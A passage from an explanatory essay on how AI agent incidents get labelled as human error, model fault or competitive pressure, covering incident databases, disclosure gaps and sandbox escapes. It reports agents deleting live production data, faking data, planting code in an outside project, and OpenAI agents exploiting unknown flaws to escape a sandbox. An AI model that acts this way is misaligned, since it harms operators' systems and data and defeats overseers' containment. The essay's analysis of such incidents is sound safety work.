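The weakest part of the structural view is the claim that changing one party's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. This is plausible for the race between developers but false for many of the accidents, since one company, Railway, made an entire class of deletions reversible within days. People can also use the view to excuse a company that was under pressure, even though the company still chose how to respond.

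The AI researcher David Krueger fears that the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", already excuse too much. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about human extinction, but its argument applies to smaller harms too. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects most of the danger to come from people who knowingly accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and neither word describes them.

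Several researchers disagreed with Krueger about the terms "accident" and "structural". John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had dealt with. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving term, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask only for more careful developers and to ignore the incentives that discourage care. Both dangers are real, but an investigator can avoid them by naming, in the same report, the pressure and the person who gave in to it.

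### Where the label sends the repairs

The choice of label has practical effects, because people tend to repair whatever they have named as the cause.

| If people call it | They tend to change | What that change alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Permissions, settings and approval steps | OpenAI closed one flaw in July, and its agents found another |
| A fault in the model | Training, or the choice of model | Railway's customers also deleted live data by hand |
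| A result of competitive pressure | The pace of deployment | PocketOS's token would have been as powerful in a slower market |

The changes also differ in who can make them and how soon. A customer can limit a key's permissions today. Only a developer can retrain a model, which takes longer and may make it less useful, as Anthropic found. Slowing deployment usually takes a regulator or an agreement among competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that national institutions can impose such rules within their own country, but no authority can impose them on competing countries. One reason "human error" is such a popular finding may be that it leads to the cheapest repair, which the customer often pays for.

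### Which events count

Whether an event enters the statistics can also depend on its label. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or certain other legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

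Under this definition, an event caused by "user error" can still be listed, since "use" and "indirectly" cover an engineer who gives an agent too much access. Amazon's statement about Kiro would therefore not settle whether that event belongs on the list. It is harder to decide whether some hours without billing information amount to harm. Mythos 5's attempt to plant code in a stranger's project would probably be a hazard, because the maintainer rejected the code.

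The OECD's public monitor applies the idea using explanations written by an AI system, which the OECD cautions are not its official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* counts the Claude intrusions as an incident even though it attributes them to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". The words in brackets give Anthropic's July explanation. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* cites both "malfunction and misuse", without saying who misused what. It also reports permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The entries are therefore a fair guide to which events happened, but a poor guide to their causes.

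The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, so an accidental deletion and a deliberate escape from a sandbox belong to the same broad category. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. Commercial pressure to connect agents quickly is more a cause of malfunctions than a harm in itself, so readers of a list arranged by type of harm can easily overlook it.

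Private companies keep lists too. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of those (55 percent), an AI system damaged a company's live systems without any attacker. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates incidents that had real consequences for somebody from demonstrations by researchers, such as EchoLeak would be. Both companies sell security products, but Enkrypt AI's distinction is sensible because a total that combines the two kinds cannot show how much damage agents have done.

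### Fifty-nine incidents with most of the details missing

Anyone who wants to divide the blame needs to know which model acted and what instructions and access it had. Companies seldom publish all of this. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent did harm that its operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents as of 30 October 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026.

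Only about 14 of the 59 disclosures (24 percent) fully explained the root cause, and only about seven (12 percent) gave the exact model and version. Across the ledger, 92 percent of the core details about the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

Manifold benefits if customers are alarmed, and it decided what counts as a full explanation. But its figures agree with the published record of individual cases. For example, Amazon has not released Kiro's instructions, and OpenAI has not published its exact prompt for ExploitGym. The ledger may even make the industry look better than it is, since it cannot include incidents that nobody disclosed.

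When the prompt is missing, nobody can tell whether the agent disobeyed or the user asked for the wrong thing. When the model's version is missing, customers cannot avoid that version and researchers cannot retest it. Claims of "human error" and "rogue AI" are then easy to make and almost impossible to check. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggests that AI companies learn from the public catalogue of software flaws, which gives each flaw a standard number and description. He admits that the comparison is imperfect and that agents' failures will be hard to standardise. The law firm Lowenstein expects that legal disputes, too, will increasingly depend on authority, attribution and evidence.

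### Routes that nobody knew about

The tool view is most convincing when the security gap was easy to find. Crane could have searched his files for keys, and Irregular could have checked whether its machines could reach the internet. The tool view is less convincing for the package server, where OpenAI's agents found flaws nobody had known about.

An invented example shows why better models make this view harder to defend. Suppose a company's sandbox has 20 flaws, and its engineers find and repair 90 percent of them, which leaves two. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, it will find an average of 0.1 escape routes per test. If a stronger agent has a 50 percent chance, the average rises tenfold to one, even though the engineers are just as careful. To get back to 0.1, they would have to find and repair 99 percent of the flaws. The real increase may be smaller,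 because the flaws that engineers miss are probably hard for agents to find too, but the number would still rise.

"Human error" is a poor description of that increase, because no person did anything worse than before. Forescout's manager advises companies to assume that a capable agent will find every reachable path, and to ensure that none gives it powers it should not have. This is sound advice, but a company cannot close a path it doesn't know about. He also advises companies to prepare ways to stop an agent and undo its actions, which is more useful here because those measures still work after the barrier has failed.

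A defender of the human-error view can argue that the error was an earlier decision. At OpenAI, that would be the decision to restart on 7 July, after the first escape had already shown how the agents used flaws. On this view, each published escape makes the next one less excusable, even as the specific mistakes become harder to find.

That reply works well against developers, who can test their models and read the results first, but much less well against the small shop with the refund agent. The shop's owner can and should limit what a key can access and cap payments. But she cannot know what routes a new model might find through her payment company's software, and she has no way to find out if the developer's disclosure omits the model's version and test results.
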